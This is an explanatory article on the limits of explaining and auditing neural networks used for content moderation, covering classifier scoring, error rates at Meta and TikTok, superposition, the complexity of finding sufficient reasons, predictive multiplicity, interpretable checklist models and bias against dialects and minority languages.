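# Limits on explaining and auditing the deep neural networks that make content decisions

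## How neural networks decide what happens to a post

Online platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok rely on software to decide whether to remove a post, restrict it, label it, push it down the feed or recommend it to strangers. Each of these automated outcomes is a content decision. Early tools followed explicit rules. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, lists spam filters, keyword blacklists and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. In 2017 Facebook described its use of artificial intelligence against violent extremist material as "fairly recent", and large platforms have since come to depend on deep neural networks for much of the work.

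A deep neural network turns a post into a number through millions or billions of small calculations, none of which corresponds to a rule that a person wrote. Its decisions therefore can't be explained the way a keyword filter's can, by checking the post against the list. This also makes biases that the network learned in training hard to find, explain and correct. People outside the company have even less to work with, because platforms keep much of what they do know to themselves. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* notes that platforms have often refused to give details of their automated moderation, or have made misleading statements about it. A law can change what a company discloses, but the network's calculations would still be just as hard to interpret.

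### How a network turns a post into a score

Suppose a woman posts about a stranger who shouted an ethnic slur at her on a bus, and she quotes the slur. The post first goes to a content classifier, a neural network that scores each post for a category such as hate speech.

Software splits her text into words and word fragments and replaces each with a list of numbers. These numbers pass through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number that reaches it by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the total, for instance one that turns negative totals into zero. In symbols, a unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ computes

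a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the w's are its weights, b is a constant and f is the simple function. The result, a, is the unit's activation, and it becomes an input to units in the next layer. The weights stay the same for every post until engineers retrain the network, while the activations differ from post to post. A final unit squeezes its total into a score between 0 and 1. With the function engineers commonly use for this, a total of 0 gives a score of 0.5 and a total of 4.6 gives 0.99.

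Engineers set the network's weights by training it on posts that people have already labelled as violating or acceptable. A training program runs each post through the network, measures how far the score is from the label, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over a very large number of examples. The trained network uses whatever patterns in the examples predict the labels, even if those patterns are unrelated to the rule.

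A classifier depends heavily on its labels. The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), whose members work in content moderation at platforms, regards trained moderators as the most reliable source of labels. User reports are less reliable, partly because some people file false reports to harass others. Spam and hate speech also keep changing, so a classifier becomes less accurate over time and engineers have to retrain it periodically.

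### From the score to an action

Platforms use thresholds to turn a model's score into a decision. TSPA gives the example of a platform that automatically removes anything scoring above 0.99 and sends anything between 0.8 and 0.99 to human review. If the post about the bus scores 0.93, it goes to human review. The score expresses the model's confidence, and somebody would have to check labelled data to find out whether 93% of posts with that score break the rules. A lower threshold catches more hate speech but also more innocent posts. Platforms choose thresholds based on how many mistakes they will tolerate and how many reviewers they have.

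Platforms increasingly use LLM moderators in place of human reviewers. An LLM moderator is a large language model that receives a written policy and a post and returns a verdict, often with a written reason. Like the classifier, it is a neural network with weights and activations, but its developers first trained it to continue text. A platform can therefore change the policy by rewriting the instructions instead of gathering thousands of new labels. The same network produces both the verdict and the written reason, but the reason does not necessarily describe how the network reached the verdict.

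If the post stays up, a ranking model determines who sees it. This neural network predicts how a particular user will react to the post, so that the platform can order that user's feed. X, for example, has published code for such a system. In a simplified version, the model might predict a 5% chance that a user likes the post and a 1% chance that the user replies. If the platform values a like at 1 point and a reply at 10, the post scores 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 points, and the platform ranks it against other posts by that score. If the platform considers the post borderline, it can halve the score. The author then loses much of her audience even though the post is still up, and she may never find out.

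### Why many removals can be wrong when few posts are misjudged

A classifier can be right about nearly every acceptable post even though a large share of its removals are wrong. Suppose a platform receives 10 million posts a day, of which 1%, or 100,000, break the rules. If the classifier catches 80% of these, the platform correctly removes 80,000 posts. If the false positive rate, the share of acceptable posts wrongly flagged, is 0.5%, the platform also removes 49,500 of the 9.9 million acceptable posts. About 38% of the 129,500 removals are therefore wrong.

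The answer depends heavily on the base rate, the share of posts that violate the rules. In the table, the classifier and the total of 10 million posts stay the same, and only the base rate changes.

| Share of posts that violate | Correct removals | Wrongful removals | Share of removals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800,000 | 45,000 | 5% |
| 1% | 80,000 | 49,500 | 38% |
| 0.1% | 8,000 | 49,950 | 86% |

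The bottom row is realistic. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. A platform that acts on rare violations therefore needs a false positive rate far below 0.5%, or a second check before removal.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, does considerably better than the worked example. Its published precision, the share of removals that were correct, averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, so roughly one removal in eleven or twelve was a mistake. To reach 91% in the worked example, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 0.08% of acceptable posts, or one in 1,250. At that precision, every million removals on Facebook would still include about 90,000 mistakes, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reported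 millions of removals a day in December 2024.

Such results sound different depending on the denominator. In a statement that Social Media Today quoted, Meta said that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content in the third quarter of 2025, and that its precision, the share of removals that were correct, was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. These figures are compatible because the platforms removed less than 1% of all content. The first figure describes the risk to an average post, while the precision figures are more useful to someone whose post has been removed.

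Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company samples content it has acted on and has people label it again, sometimes with two reviewers and a third to break ties. The resulting figure therefore measures agreement with Meta's own reading of its rules, and it covers the work of software and human reviewers together. It is also a global average, which can hide high error rates in a particular language or policy area. According to EFF, documents leaked by the Meta whistleblower Frances Haugen showed that the company's terrorism-detection algorithms wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time, though that figure is old.

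allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports that TikTok removed about 188.3 million of more than 42.2 billion videos in the second quarter of 2026, or 0.4%, and that automated systems detected 97.4% of the violations. TikTok reinstated around 6.3 million videos after successful appeals, about 3% of removals. This figure is only partly comparable to Meta's 8–9% because it counts only mistakes that users contested and TikTok conceded. The true error rate is probably higher.

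Mistakes also come in bursts, because one fault affects every post that passes through the system. In March 2021, Twitter suspended users for up to 12 hours for tweeting the word "Memphis", and TSPA notes that the exact automation responsible remains unknown. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes a milder case in late 2025, a brief rise of over 100% in false positives, to a bug.

### The move to language models in 2026

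For years Meta combined classifiers with large numbers of human reviewers, many of them employed by contractors such as Accenture. In March 2026 the company announced that it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" over the next few years, wherever they consistently outperformed existing methods, and would rely less on outside vendors (Meta, 2026). Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools use large language models.

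Meta described the early tests as promising. In one category, adult sexual solicitation, the systems caught twice as much violating content as its review teams and cut the error rate by more than 60%. They worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while earlier coverage was about 80 languages. People would still make the most consequential decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement.

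In June the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the plans, reported that Meta was replacing human reviewers with AI. According to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of that report, language models had taken over about 50% of requests for human review during the year, and human review of some types of content might fall by more than 90%. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) also limits the larger figure to specific content formats, while Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) loosely presents it as a share of staff. The 50% is a share of requests for human review, not of all content decisions, many of which classifiers had long been making before any reviewer saw the case.

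By November, employees were telling the Guardian that the result was a mess. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises their complaints that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up, while some of the remaining teams have half or two-thirds of their former staff. Users affected by a mistake find it harder to reach anyone who can fix it. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more actual violations.

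These accounts can both be true. A 13% reduction means that the systems get 87 decisions wrong where people would get 100 wrong. That is an average, so results could still be worse in particular languages or on posts that depend on context. Meta's statement included neither a breakdown by language nor the underlying error rate. Meta's other published figures offer some support for the claimed reduction. Precision on Instagram rose from "more than 87%" in the third quarter of 2025 to around 92% by mid-2026, and Meta credits language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025. But the precision figures do not separate the new systems from the old ones, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from the language models.

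Outsiders have the same difficulty with single cases. In July the New York Times reported on people who had lost their accounts by mistake, including a couple in Portugal whose English-teaching business had nearly a million followers. According to *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026), a Meta spokesman replied that the company's older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper raised. That may well be right, but account holders cannot check which system made the decision.

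According to Drecksler (2026) in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*, TikTok also cut its number of moderators for the region from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in the first half of 2026, and automated systems carried out 94.1% of removals there with no human review.

### Explaining, justifying and auditing

Suppose the platform removes the post about the bus, and the woman asks why. An explanation identifies what in the input, the network or the training data produced the decision. For example, the quoted slur might have raised the score from 0.20 to 0.93. A justification names a rule and shows that the post falls under it. If the platform's policy bans slurs but allows people to quote them to condemn them, the slur's effect on the score explains the removal but does not justify it.

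A decision can also be justified under the rules when the model reached it for an unrelated reason. TSPA describes a spam filter that learns to recognise the email address format of one large spammer. Every message it blocks may be spam that the rules prohibit, but the address format has nothing to do with what makes a message spam, and performance drops when the spammer changes it. TSPA describes explainability as "some kind of justification for the prediction", which treats justifying a decision and explaining what caused it as the same thing. The difference matters when a platform answers a complaint, because a user who receives a notice citing the hate speech policy learns which rule the platform applied but not what caused the score.

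An audit is a structured check of a system against a stated question or rule, usually across many decisions, by the system's owner or someone else. An auditor might collect a thousand posts that quote slurs in order to condemn them and count how many the classifier flags. The count could reveal a serious problem without explaining why any particular post was removed. An audit also depends on accurate measurement. Meta said in March 2026 that it had begun using AI to help measure how common violating content is. If the measuring tool makes some of the same errors as the enforcement tool, the resulting figures could miss them.

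Explanations also need checking. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network computed, and plausible if people find it convincing. Most readers would accept a display that highlights the slur as the cause of the removal. If an engineer then deletes the slur and the score stays at 0.93, the explanation was plausible but not faithful, and a platform that relied on it would look for the fault in the wrong place.

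How far anyone can test such things depends on their access to the system. With black-box access, a person can only send inputs and see outputs, which is enough to delete a word and see how the score changes. With white-box access, they can also run the model themselves and inspect its weights and internal activations. An ordinary user has less access than either, and typically sees one outcome for one post, with no score and no chance to try variations. Platforms have a reason for some of this secrecy, since violators could use exact details of the models to evade them. But disclosure would not make the network itself easy to explain. Even a platform's engineers, who can look up every weight and record every activation for the post about the bus, can have trouble saying why it scored 0.93.

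## Why a deep network's decision is hard to trace

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine ‘thinks’*, distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, a lack of technical training, and the nature and scale of machine-learning algorithms. Any of these may keep someone from finding out why a platform removed a post, and the woman who posted about the bus faces all three.

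Disclosure can reduce secrecy, and an expert can help someone who lacks training. But the network itself would still be opaque, for several reasons.

### Units that respond to many concepts

An engineer could trace the decision fairly easily if one unit in the network responded only to slurs, another only to quotations and another only to expressions of disapproval. Some image networks do contain units that respond to a single recognisable feature, such as a curve. In large language models such units seem to be rare, according to Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) in *Toy Models of Superposition*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to city names, date formats, programming code and proper names. If that unit is active for the post about the bus, the engineer can't tell from its activation which of these the network detected. Demichelis (2024)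 writes in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* that a value of 0.42 at neuron 456 means nothing.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts, or features, than it has units. The network represents each feature as a direction, meaning a pattern of activation across many units, so each unit helps represent many features.

Elhage and colleagues built very small networks to see when a network stores more features than it has dimensions. One network had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features often occurred together, the network stored the two most important ones, each in its own dimension, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, pointing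 to the corners of a pentagon.

Such packing causes errors, as the pentagon shows. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, and the network reads off a feature by measuring how far the activations point in that feature's direction. If only feature A is present, with strength 1, A's direction gives a reading of 1. The two neighbouring features are absent but still give readings of cos 72°, or about 0.31, and the remaining two give cos 144°, or about −0.81. A function that turns negative readings into zero removes the −0.81 readings, and subtracting a suitable constant first can suppress the 0.31 readings. But if both of A's neighbours are present and A is absent, A gives a false reading of 0.62. The network can tolerate this as long as the features rarely occur together.

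Larger networks have room for far more features. A space with n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. Rare features are well suited to sharing units because they are seldom active at the same time. A network might therefore store an insult used by only one small community in a less accessible form than a common slur.

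Features can also be hard to recover from a layer. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that in theoretical models the simplest method, a single linear map, needs a layer whose width grows almost with the square of the number of features present at once. More elaborate optimisation can work with a width that grows only in proportion to that number. One practical approach is to train an auxiliary network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the features.

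It is uncertain how far this applies to the models that platforms use. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear which findings from their small networks would generalise to real ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Units that respond to several concepts do not prove superposition, since they can have other causes. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) gives the example of features that are rotated relative to the units, so that each unit responds partly to several features. An engineer who inspects units one by one has the same problem in either case, but a rotation would be easier to undo because no two features would have to share space.

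### Words that count only in combination

Attributing a deep network's score to individual words is also hard, because the effect of each word depends on the words around it. In a keyword filter, by contrast, a banned word has the same effect wherever it occurs. Demichelis notes that language software usually processes a word as part of a group and rarely in isolation.

A single unit is enough to produce this dependence. Suppose x₁ is 1 if a post names an ethnic group and 0 otherwise, x₂ is 1 if the post calls for exclusion and 0 otherwise, and the unit computes

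a = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The unit's activation is 1 if the group name and the call for exclusion are both present, and 0 otherwise. Deleting the group name lowers the activation from 1 to 0, so an engineer might conclude that the name was responsible for all of it. Deleting the call for exclusion instead has the same result. Each part seems to account for 100% of the effect, and there is no uniquely correct way to divide the credit between them.

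Hate speech often depends on how words combine. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for LLM moderators, includes the sentence "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools." None of its words is a slur, and without "not" the sentence would support inclusion. Two of the language models flagged it, but a third, OLMo-2-7B, did not. In the post about the bus, the words around the slur should instead reduce its effect.

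A deep network stacks many layers of such units, so an interaction between two words can itself interact with a third. A post of 30 words contains 435 pairs, 4,060 triples and more than a billion subsets. Most of these won't matter to the score, but nobody knows in advance which ones do.

### Finding the shortest sufficient reason

A sufficient reason is a part of the input that guarantees the network's verdict whatever the rest of the input contains. If a slur and one other word guarantee that the network flags a post, those two words are a sufficient reason. The whole post is always a sufficient reason too, but a shorter one is more informative. Computer scientists have proved that finding the shortest sufficient reason is hard in general.

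Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied the following problem: given a network, an input and a number k, is there a sufficient reason of at most k parts of the input? Their networks have rational weights, a yes/no output and yes/no inputs, such as whether each word on a list occurs in the post. Every unit before the output turns negative totals into zero. For these networks, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

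This makes it one of the hardest problems in a class that most computer scientists believe to be harder than NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve it for every such network in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size. It is difficult because the algorithm has to find a suitable set of inputs and also establish that the verdict holds for every possible setting of the others. If 30 yes/no inputs remain open, there are more than a billion settings.

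Barceló and colleagues compared networks to linear models and decision diagrams, which people usually consider easier to interpret. A linear model adds up a fixed weight for each input. A decision diagram is a generalised decision tree that classifies an input through a series of yes/no questions. "Polynomial" in the table means that a reasonably fast algorithm exists.

| Question about a verdict | Linear model | Decision diagram | Neural network |
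|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of inputs a sufficient reason? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k inputs? | Polynomial | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can changing at most k inputs reverse the verdict? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many settings of the rest lead to a "yes"? | #P-complete | Polynomial | #P-complete |

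Neural networks are at least as hard to explain as the alternatives in every row. Linear models are no easier on the last question, so whether a model is "interpretable" depends partly on what someone wants to know. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers later found similar hardness results for tree ensembles, which combine the predictions of many decision trees and are not readable as a whole, though each tree may be.

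Real language models work with continuous numbers instead of yes/no inputs, but *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025) proves that the problem remains Σ₂ᵖ-complete for continuous inputs. The paper also describes training networks to produce short sufficient reasons along with their verdicts. A serious limitation of all these results is that they concern the worst case, so they do not show that the post about the bus is a hard case. A platform may also be content with a reason that is short but not provably the shortest, or with one that holds for most variations instead of all of them, although *Unifying Formal Explanations* reports that finding the second kind is also hard in the worst case. If P ≠ NP, the theorems rule out a fast method that always finds the shortest exact reason.

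### A rule that exists only in the labels

Even a short and faithful reason for a decision would not reveal the general rule the network follows. A classifier learns from labels, which record a verdict but not the reason for it. Demichelis recalls an image classifier that mistook snowy landscapes for wolves because every wolf in its training photos stood in snow. The labels were correct, but a rule for detecting snow fitted them as well as a rule for detecting wolves.

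He compares this to a thought experiment by the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit, and cannot tell whether the word means the rabbit, its ears or its posture. A hundred posts that contain slurs and are labeled "violating" are compatible with a rule against slurs, a rule against attacking ethnic groups and a rule against angry posts. Adding acceptable posts that quote slurs would eliminate the first rule, but no finite set of examples eliminates every unintended rule.

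Demichelis concludes that hoping to fully explain such systems is undoubtedly futile, since people can't completely state their own criteria for naming things either. That seems too pessimistic for content moderation, where platforms write down much of what they prohibit. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) count 26,298 words in Meta's policies, and an LLM moderator can be given such a text directly.

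Majumdar and colleagues tested how much the written policy helps. They labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky and gave several models either Bluesky's policy or examples of earlier decisions. Adding detailed rules to bare category descriptions roughly halved how often the models flagged posts. They scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision with the share of violations caught. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, did about as well when it had to infer the criterion from past decisions (0.59) as when it was given the policy (0.60). Bluesky's own moderation system scored 0.22.

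The researchers also asked models to cite the rules behind their verdicts on posts that Bluesky had moderated. Gemma 4 never cited 50.3% of the policy's 177 rules, and Qwen 3.5 never cited 47.5%. Some of those rules may not have applied to any of the posts, and a citation is only the model's own account of its decision. But when the two models reached different verdicts, they tended to cite different rules. Gemma often labelled a post rude where Qwen cited an exception and labelled it safe. Both were given the same text, so the policy did not settle how a model should weigh a rule against its exceptions. That depended on the networks' weights, which nobody wrote by hand.

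### Equally accurate networks that disagree

More than one rule can fit the labels, so training can produce many networks that are about equally accurate but judge individual posts differently. Marx, Calmon and Ustun call this predictive multiplicity (*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, 2019).

Accuracy limits how often two classifiers can disagree. On a yes/no question, they can disagree about a post only if one of them is wrong. If each is 90% accurate, they can disagree on at most 20% of posts, which happens when they never misjudge the same post. More generally, if one model has an error rate of R and a competitor's error rate is at most R + ε, they disagree on at most 2R + ε of cases.

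Two very accurate classifiers can disagree on only a small share of posts, but the disagreement can still affect many removals. In the earlier example of a platform with 10 million posts a day, the classifier missed 20,000 violations and wrongly removed 49,500 acceptable posts, which makes it more than 99% accurate. A second classifier with the same error counts could disagree with it on at most 1.4% of posts. But it could wrongly remove 49,500 completely different posts, so the choice of classifier would determine which users wrongly lost posts.

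*Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (Gomez, Machado and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a model's decisions depend on chance in training. The researchers started with a language model designed to detect toxic text and trained 40 copies of it further on the same data, changing only the random seed. This number determines the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. They discarded five networks that performed worse than a published reference model and ran the other 35 on four collections of toxic and harmless statements.

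At least two of the 35 networks disagreed about 34.2% of the texts. This figure depends partly on the number of networks, because each additional one adds another chance of disagreement. The average disagreement between two networks, 8.3%, is more relevant to a user because it is roughly the chance that another seed would have changed the verdict on a given text. On a typical contested text, about five of the 35 networks disagreed with the rest. With a second model and 16 usable networks, at least two networks disagreed about 23.9% of the texts, and the average disagreement between two networks was 6.9%.

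Gomez and colleagues compare the networks to judges who flip coins. The analogy fits how the network is chosen but is misleading about how it behaves afterwards. Chance plays a part only during training, and the chosen network then makes the same decision on the same text every time. A user who resubmits a post will therefore see no sign of chance. Neither will an engineer who examines only the deployed network, because the arbitrariness is visible only when it is compared with others. An accurate explanation of why this network removed the post could still omit that an equally good network would have left it up.

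The disagreement also affected some groups more than others. The first set of networks disagreed on 35% of statements targeting LGBTQ people and around 30% of misogynist or misandrist statements. They sometimes disagreed even on texts that all human annotators had agreed on, so the texts' ambiguity can't explain all of the disagreement.

These percentages probably overstate the problem on a real platform. The researchers deliberately chose difficult texts, while most posts on a platform are much easier to judge. The reference model was only 58% to 68% accurate on three of the four collections, and at 60% accuracy, two classifiers could in theory disagree on up to 80% of cases. The experiment still shows that seeds alone can change verdicts. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) also found that seeds cause significant variability when researchers fine-tune language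 models for general language tests.

Work on current moderation systems mostly compares different products, whose developers also made different choices about data and design. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) ran more than 1.3 million artificial sentences through seven systems. For the hateful sentences, average scores ranged from 0.514 with Google's Perspective API to 0.943 with Mistral's moderation service. Part of this gap may only reflect different scales, which a platform could correct by changing its threshold, but a threshold can't correct differences in how systems rank the same content. OpenAI's moderation service gave hateful sentences about Christians an average of 0.814 and the same sentences about "woke people" 0.417, while Perspective's averages were 0.588 and 0.508.

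Human moderators disagree too. In *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026), language models agreed with Bluesky's moderators about whether posts were rude in 84–91% of cases, and human moderators agreed with each other in 83–92%. By that measure, replacing a person with a language model need not make decisions less consistent. But when two moderators disagree, a platform can ask them to discuss the post and agree on a reading of the rule. It can't settle a disagreement between two networks this way because it has no comparable reasons to examine, though it can train several networks and use the majority decision.

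Platforms act on scores as well as yes/no verdicts, so the choice between models can matter even when their verdicts agree. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) shows two models that give the same yes/no answer for every example, but one assigns a particular example a risk of 9.3% and the other 40%. If a platform demoted every post with a risk above 30%, a post with those scores would be demoted under the second model but not the first.

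### Models that are readable by design

If many different models perform equally well, a simple one may be among them. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has proposed that developers of systems for high-stakes decisions stop trying to explain black boxes and use interpretable models instead. An interpretable model serves as its own explanation, so the explanation is necessarily faithful to the model. Work by Semenova and Rudin, cited by Marx and colleagues, uses the size of the set of competing models to identify settings in which simple models do well.

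Rule-based systems and linear models do not seem well suited to language. Fasching and Lelkes note that early rule-based systems were too rigid and missed most hate speech in real-world data. A linear model can consider many more words, but it gives a slur the same weight in an attack as in a complaint about one. Demichelis objects more generally that a neural network is useful because it can adapt to situations that fixed rules do not cover, and that making it follow such rules would remove that advantage.

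Concept-based models are a compromise. In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer ten yes/no questions about each text, such as whether it targets a protected group, whether it contains a slur and whether the author endorses the hateful language or only quotes it. A small decision tree then turned the answers into a verdict. If this system flagged the post about the bus, an engineer could follow the path through the tree and might find that the language model had mistaken the quotation for endorsement.

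The researchers compared the checklist with fine-tuning, which adapts a language model to classify hate speech directly. For the larger models, they trained only a small set of added weights and left the original ones unchanged. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a system ranks a randomly chosen hateful text above a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. These are the results for Gemma 3 27B, the largest model they tested:

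| Training data | Same dataset, checklist | Same dataset, fine-tuned | Other datasets, checklist | Other datasets, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 0.837 | 0.915 | 0.883 | 0.864 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.846 | 0.913 | 0.870 | 0.889 |
| Stormfront | 0.900 | 0.950 | 0.846 | 0.862 |

The checklist scored 0.05 to 0.08 lower than the other method on texts from the dataset that supplied the training labels. On other datasets the two were within 0.02 of each other, and the checklist scored higher once. A platform that trains on its own posts is closer to the first situation, but the other method's advantage would shrink as language and policies changed. The checklist also did much better than asking the same model directly whether a text was hate speech, with an AUC of 0.802 against 0.605 on HateXplain. Some of that gain may come from the labelled examples used to train the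 tree, since the direct question used none.

Asking ten questions also takes more computing than asking one. Gemma 3 27B needed about 2.7 seconds per text on one workstation graphics card. At that speed, a platform with 10 million posts a day would need more than 300 of these cards running continuously, although it could use the checklist only for doubtful cases.

The larger limitation is that only the last step is readable. The tree shows that the language model answered "yes" to the question about endorsement, but not why, and that answer is as hard to trace as any other network output. The opaque part would be at least as important for images. A single pixel, unlike a word, means nothing to a reader, so a network has to turn pixels into concepts before a simple rule can use them. If the network had learned to recognise wolves by the snow around them, the readable part would show only that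 the picture contained a wolf. Girón and colleagues tested only text, so their results cannot be used to estimate how much accuracy a checklist would lose on images.

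## How bias gets into content classifiers and how it is measured

The wolf classifier relied on snow because its training photos showed wolves with snow. A content classifier can similarly learn to associate a group of people, or the way they speak, with abuse. This embedded bias is a systematic difference in how a network treats groups or dialects, learned from its data or labels. It can cause the network to remove content wrongly or to miss abuse against a group.

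### Identity words, dialects and reclaimed slurs

People who attack a group usually name it, so a word such as "gay" may occur more often in abusive training posts than in harmless ones. Training then adjusts the weights so that the word raises the toxicity score, and a harmless sentence such as "I am a gay man" can score high. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) recounts that Dixon and colleagues showed this effect in 2018 and proposed measuring it with artificial test sentences.

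Neutral identity words can appear mostly in training examples labelled as hate speech. In HateXplain, a collection of short labelled texts, 85% of the sentences containing neutral identity words such as "women", "gay" and "muslim" had a hate speech label, according to *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025). A network trained on these sentences could classify most of them correctly by treating the words as evidence of hate. A few people can also dominate a dataset. In one 2016 dataset, 70% of the sexist tweets and 90% of the racist ones came from a single author, so a classifier may partly learn that person's writing habits.

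Annotators can introduce bias through their labels. According to Sabadin and colleagues, a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues found that features of African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary, correlated with toxicity labels in widely used datasets. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when told which dialect it was probably in. The tweets had not changed, so at least part of the bias came from how people read them. In a 2022 study, Sap's team found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate the dialect as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A classifier trained on such labels can therefore learn to flag harmless posts in the dialect and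 miss abuse of Black people.

Reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves to express pride or solidarity, cause a similar problem. HateCheck, a set of test sentences from 2021, includes "We fought hard for queer rights." Its creators tested four models, two of them commercial, which judged only about 18% to 40% of the reclaimed slurs correctly but handled harmless profanity almost perfectly. Sabadin and colleagues attribute this to training data that contains plenty of harmless swearing but few slurs used in solidarity. That is plausible, although the test did not examine the training data.

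### Missing context, smaller languages and shared thresholds

Classifiers often receive the text of a post and little else. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats", which is alarming if an unknown adult sends it to a 13-year-old but harmless if an older sibling is planning a surprise present. A classifier that receives only the text has to give it the same score in both cases.

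When a comment lacks context, a model may rely on associations from its training. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo labeled the comment "Yes you are." as toxic. About half of the harmless comments that GPT-4o wrongly flagged contained no offensive term. The researchers then asked three models to describe an imagined author and situation for such comments. For wrongly flagged comments, these scenarios involved women more than men. The scenarios do not show what caused the verdicts, but adding a short topic cue to the comments did change how often the models flagged them.

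In smaller languages, a classifier may have seen few examples of either abuse or ordinary speech. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for a company that builds safety systems, tested five open systems in eleven languages. One test used hateful sentences with no slurs, profanity or explicit insults. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a language model for screening requests to chatbots, missed 8.6% of them in English, 63.4% in Arabic and 77.1% in Hindi written in Latin script. Its average AUC in nine of the languages was 0.81, compared with 0.65 for a much smaller version, but the larger size did not help in Latin-script Hindi, where both scored 0.54, barely better than guessing. Neither model was designed to moderate hate speech, so a specialised system might do better.

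More training text would not necessarily help a classifier recognise insults to minorities. In *Mod-Guide* (Das, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 22 members of Bangladesh's Hindu and Chakma minorities helped compile 132 insensitive statements and explained why they were hurtful. Remarks about idol worship or diet, for instance, can demean people without using abusive words. Someone outside the community may not recognise the insult, and a model trained mainly on the majority's writing may not detect it either.

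A platform can also introduce bias after training by choosing one threshold for everyone. Suppose 95% of acceptable posts are in a majority dialect and 5% are in a minority dialect, and engineers choose a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of acceptable posts overall. The false positive rate could then be 0.8% for the majority dialect and 4.8% for the minority dialect, since 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 4.8 = 1. The classifier would wrongly flag acceptable posts in the minority dialect six times as often, but this would be hard to detect from the overall rate.

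Sabadin and colleagues found that a multilingual toxicity classifier typically gave harmless test sentences a score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At its default threshold of 0.5, it flagged 42% of the harmless French sentences and 58% of the Portuguese ones. It also missed 54% of the implicit hate in French but only 25% in Portuguese. Separate thresholds for each language could make these rates more similar, but the classifier would still be poor at telling implicit hate from harmless sentences, since its AUC was 0.53 in French and 0.62 in Portuguese.

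### Measuring bias

The simplest measures compare error rates between groups. For each group, an auditor calculates the false positive rate and its counterpart for violating posts:

false negative rate = violating posts missed ÷ all violating posts

Measuring bias on posts about a group is different from measuring it on posts by the group's members. A classifier could handle posts about Muslims fairly and still misclassify posts by Muslims, or the reverse.

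Measuring bias requires both the false positive rate and the false negative rate, because a classifier can look good on one while failing on the other. A keyword list that Sabadin and colleagues tested flagged 53% of the harmless sentences in English and none of those in romanised Hindi. But the list contained Hindi words only in their native script, so it also missed all of the implicit hate in romanised Hindi.

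To summarise the differences in one number, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, add up each group's distance from the average:

disparity = Σ |rate of group g − average rate of all groups|

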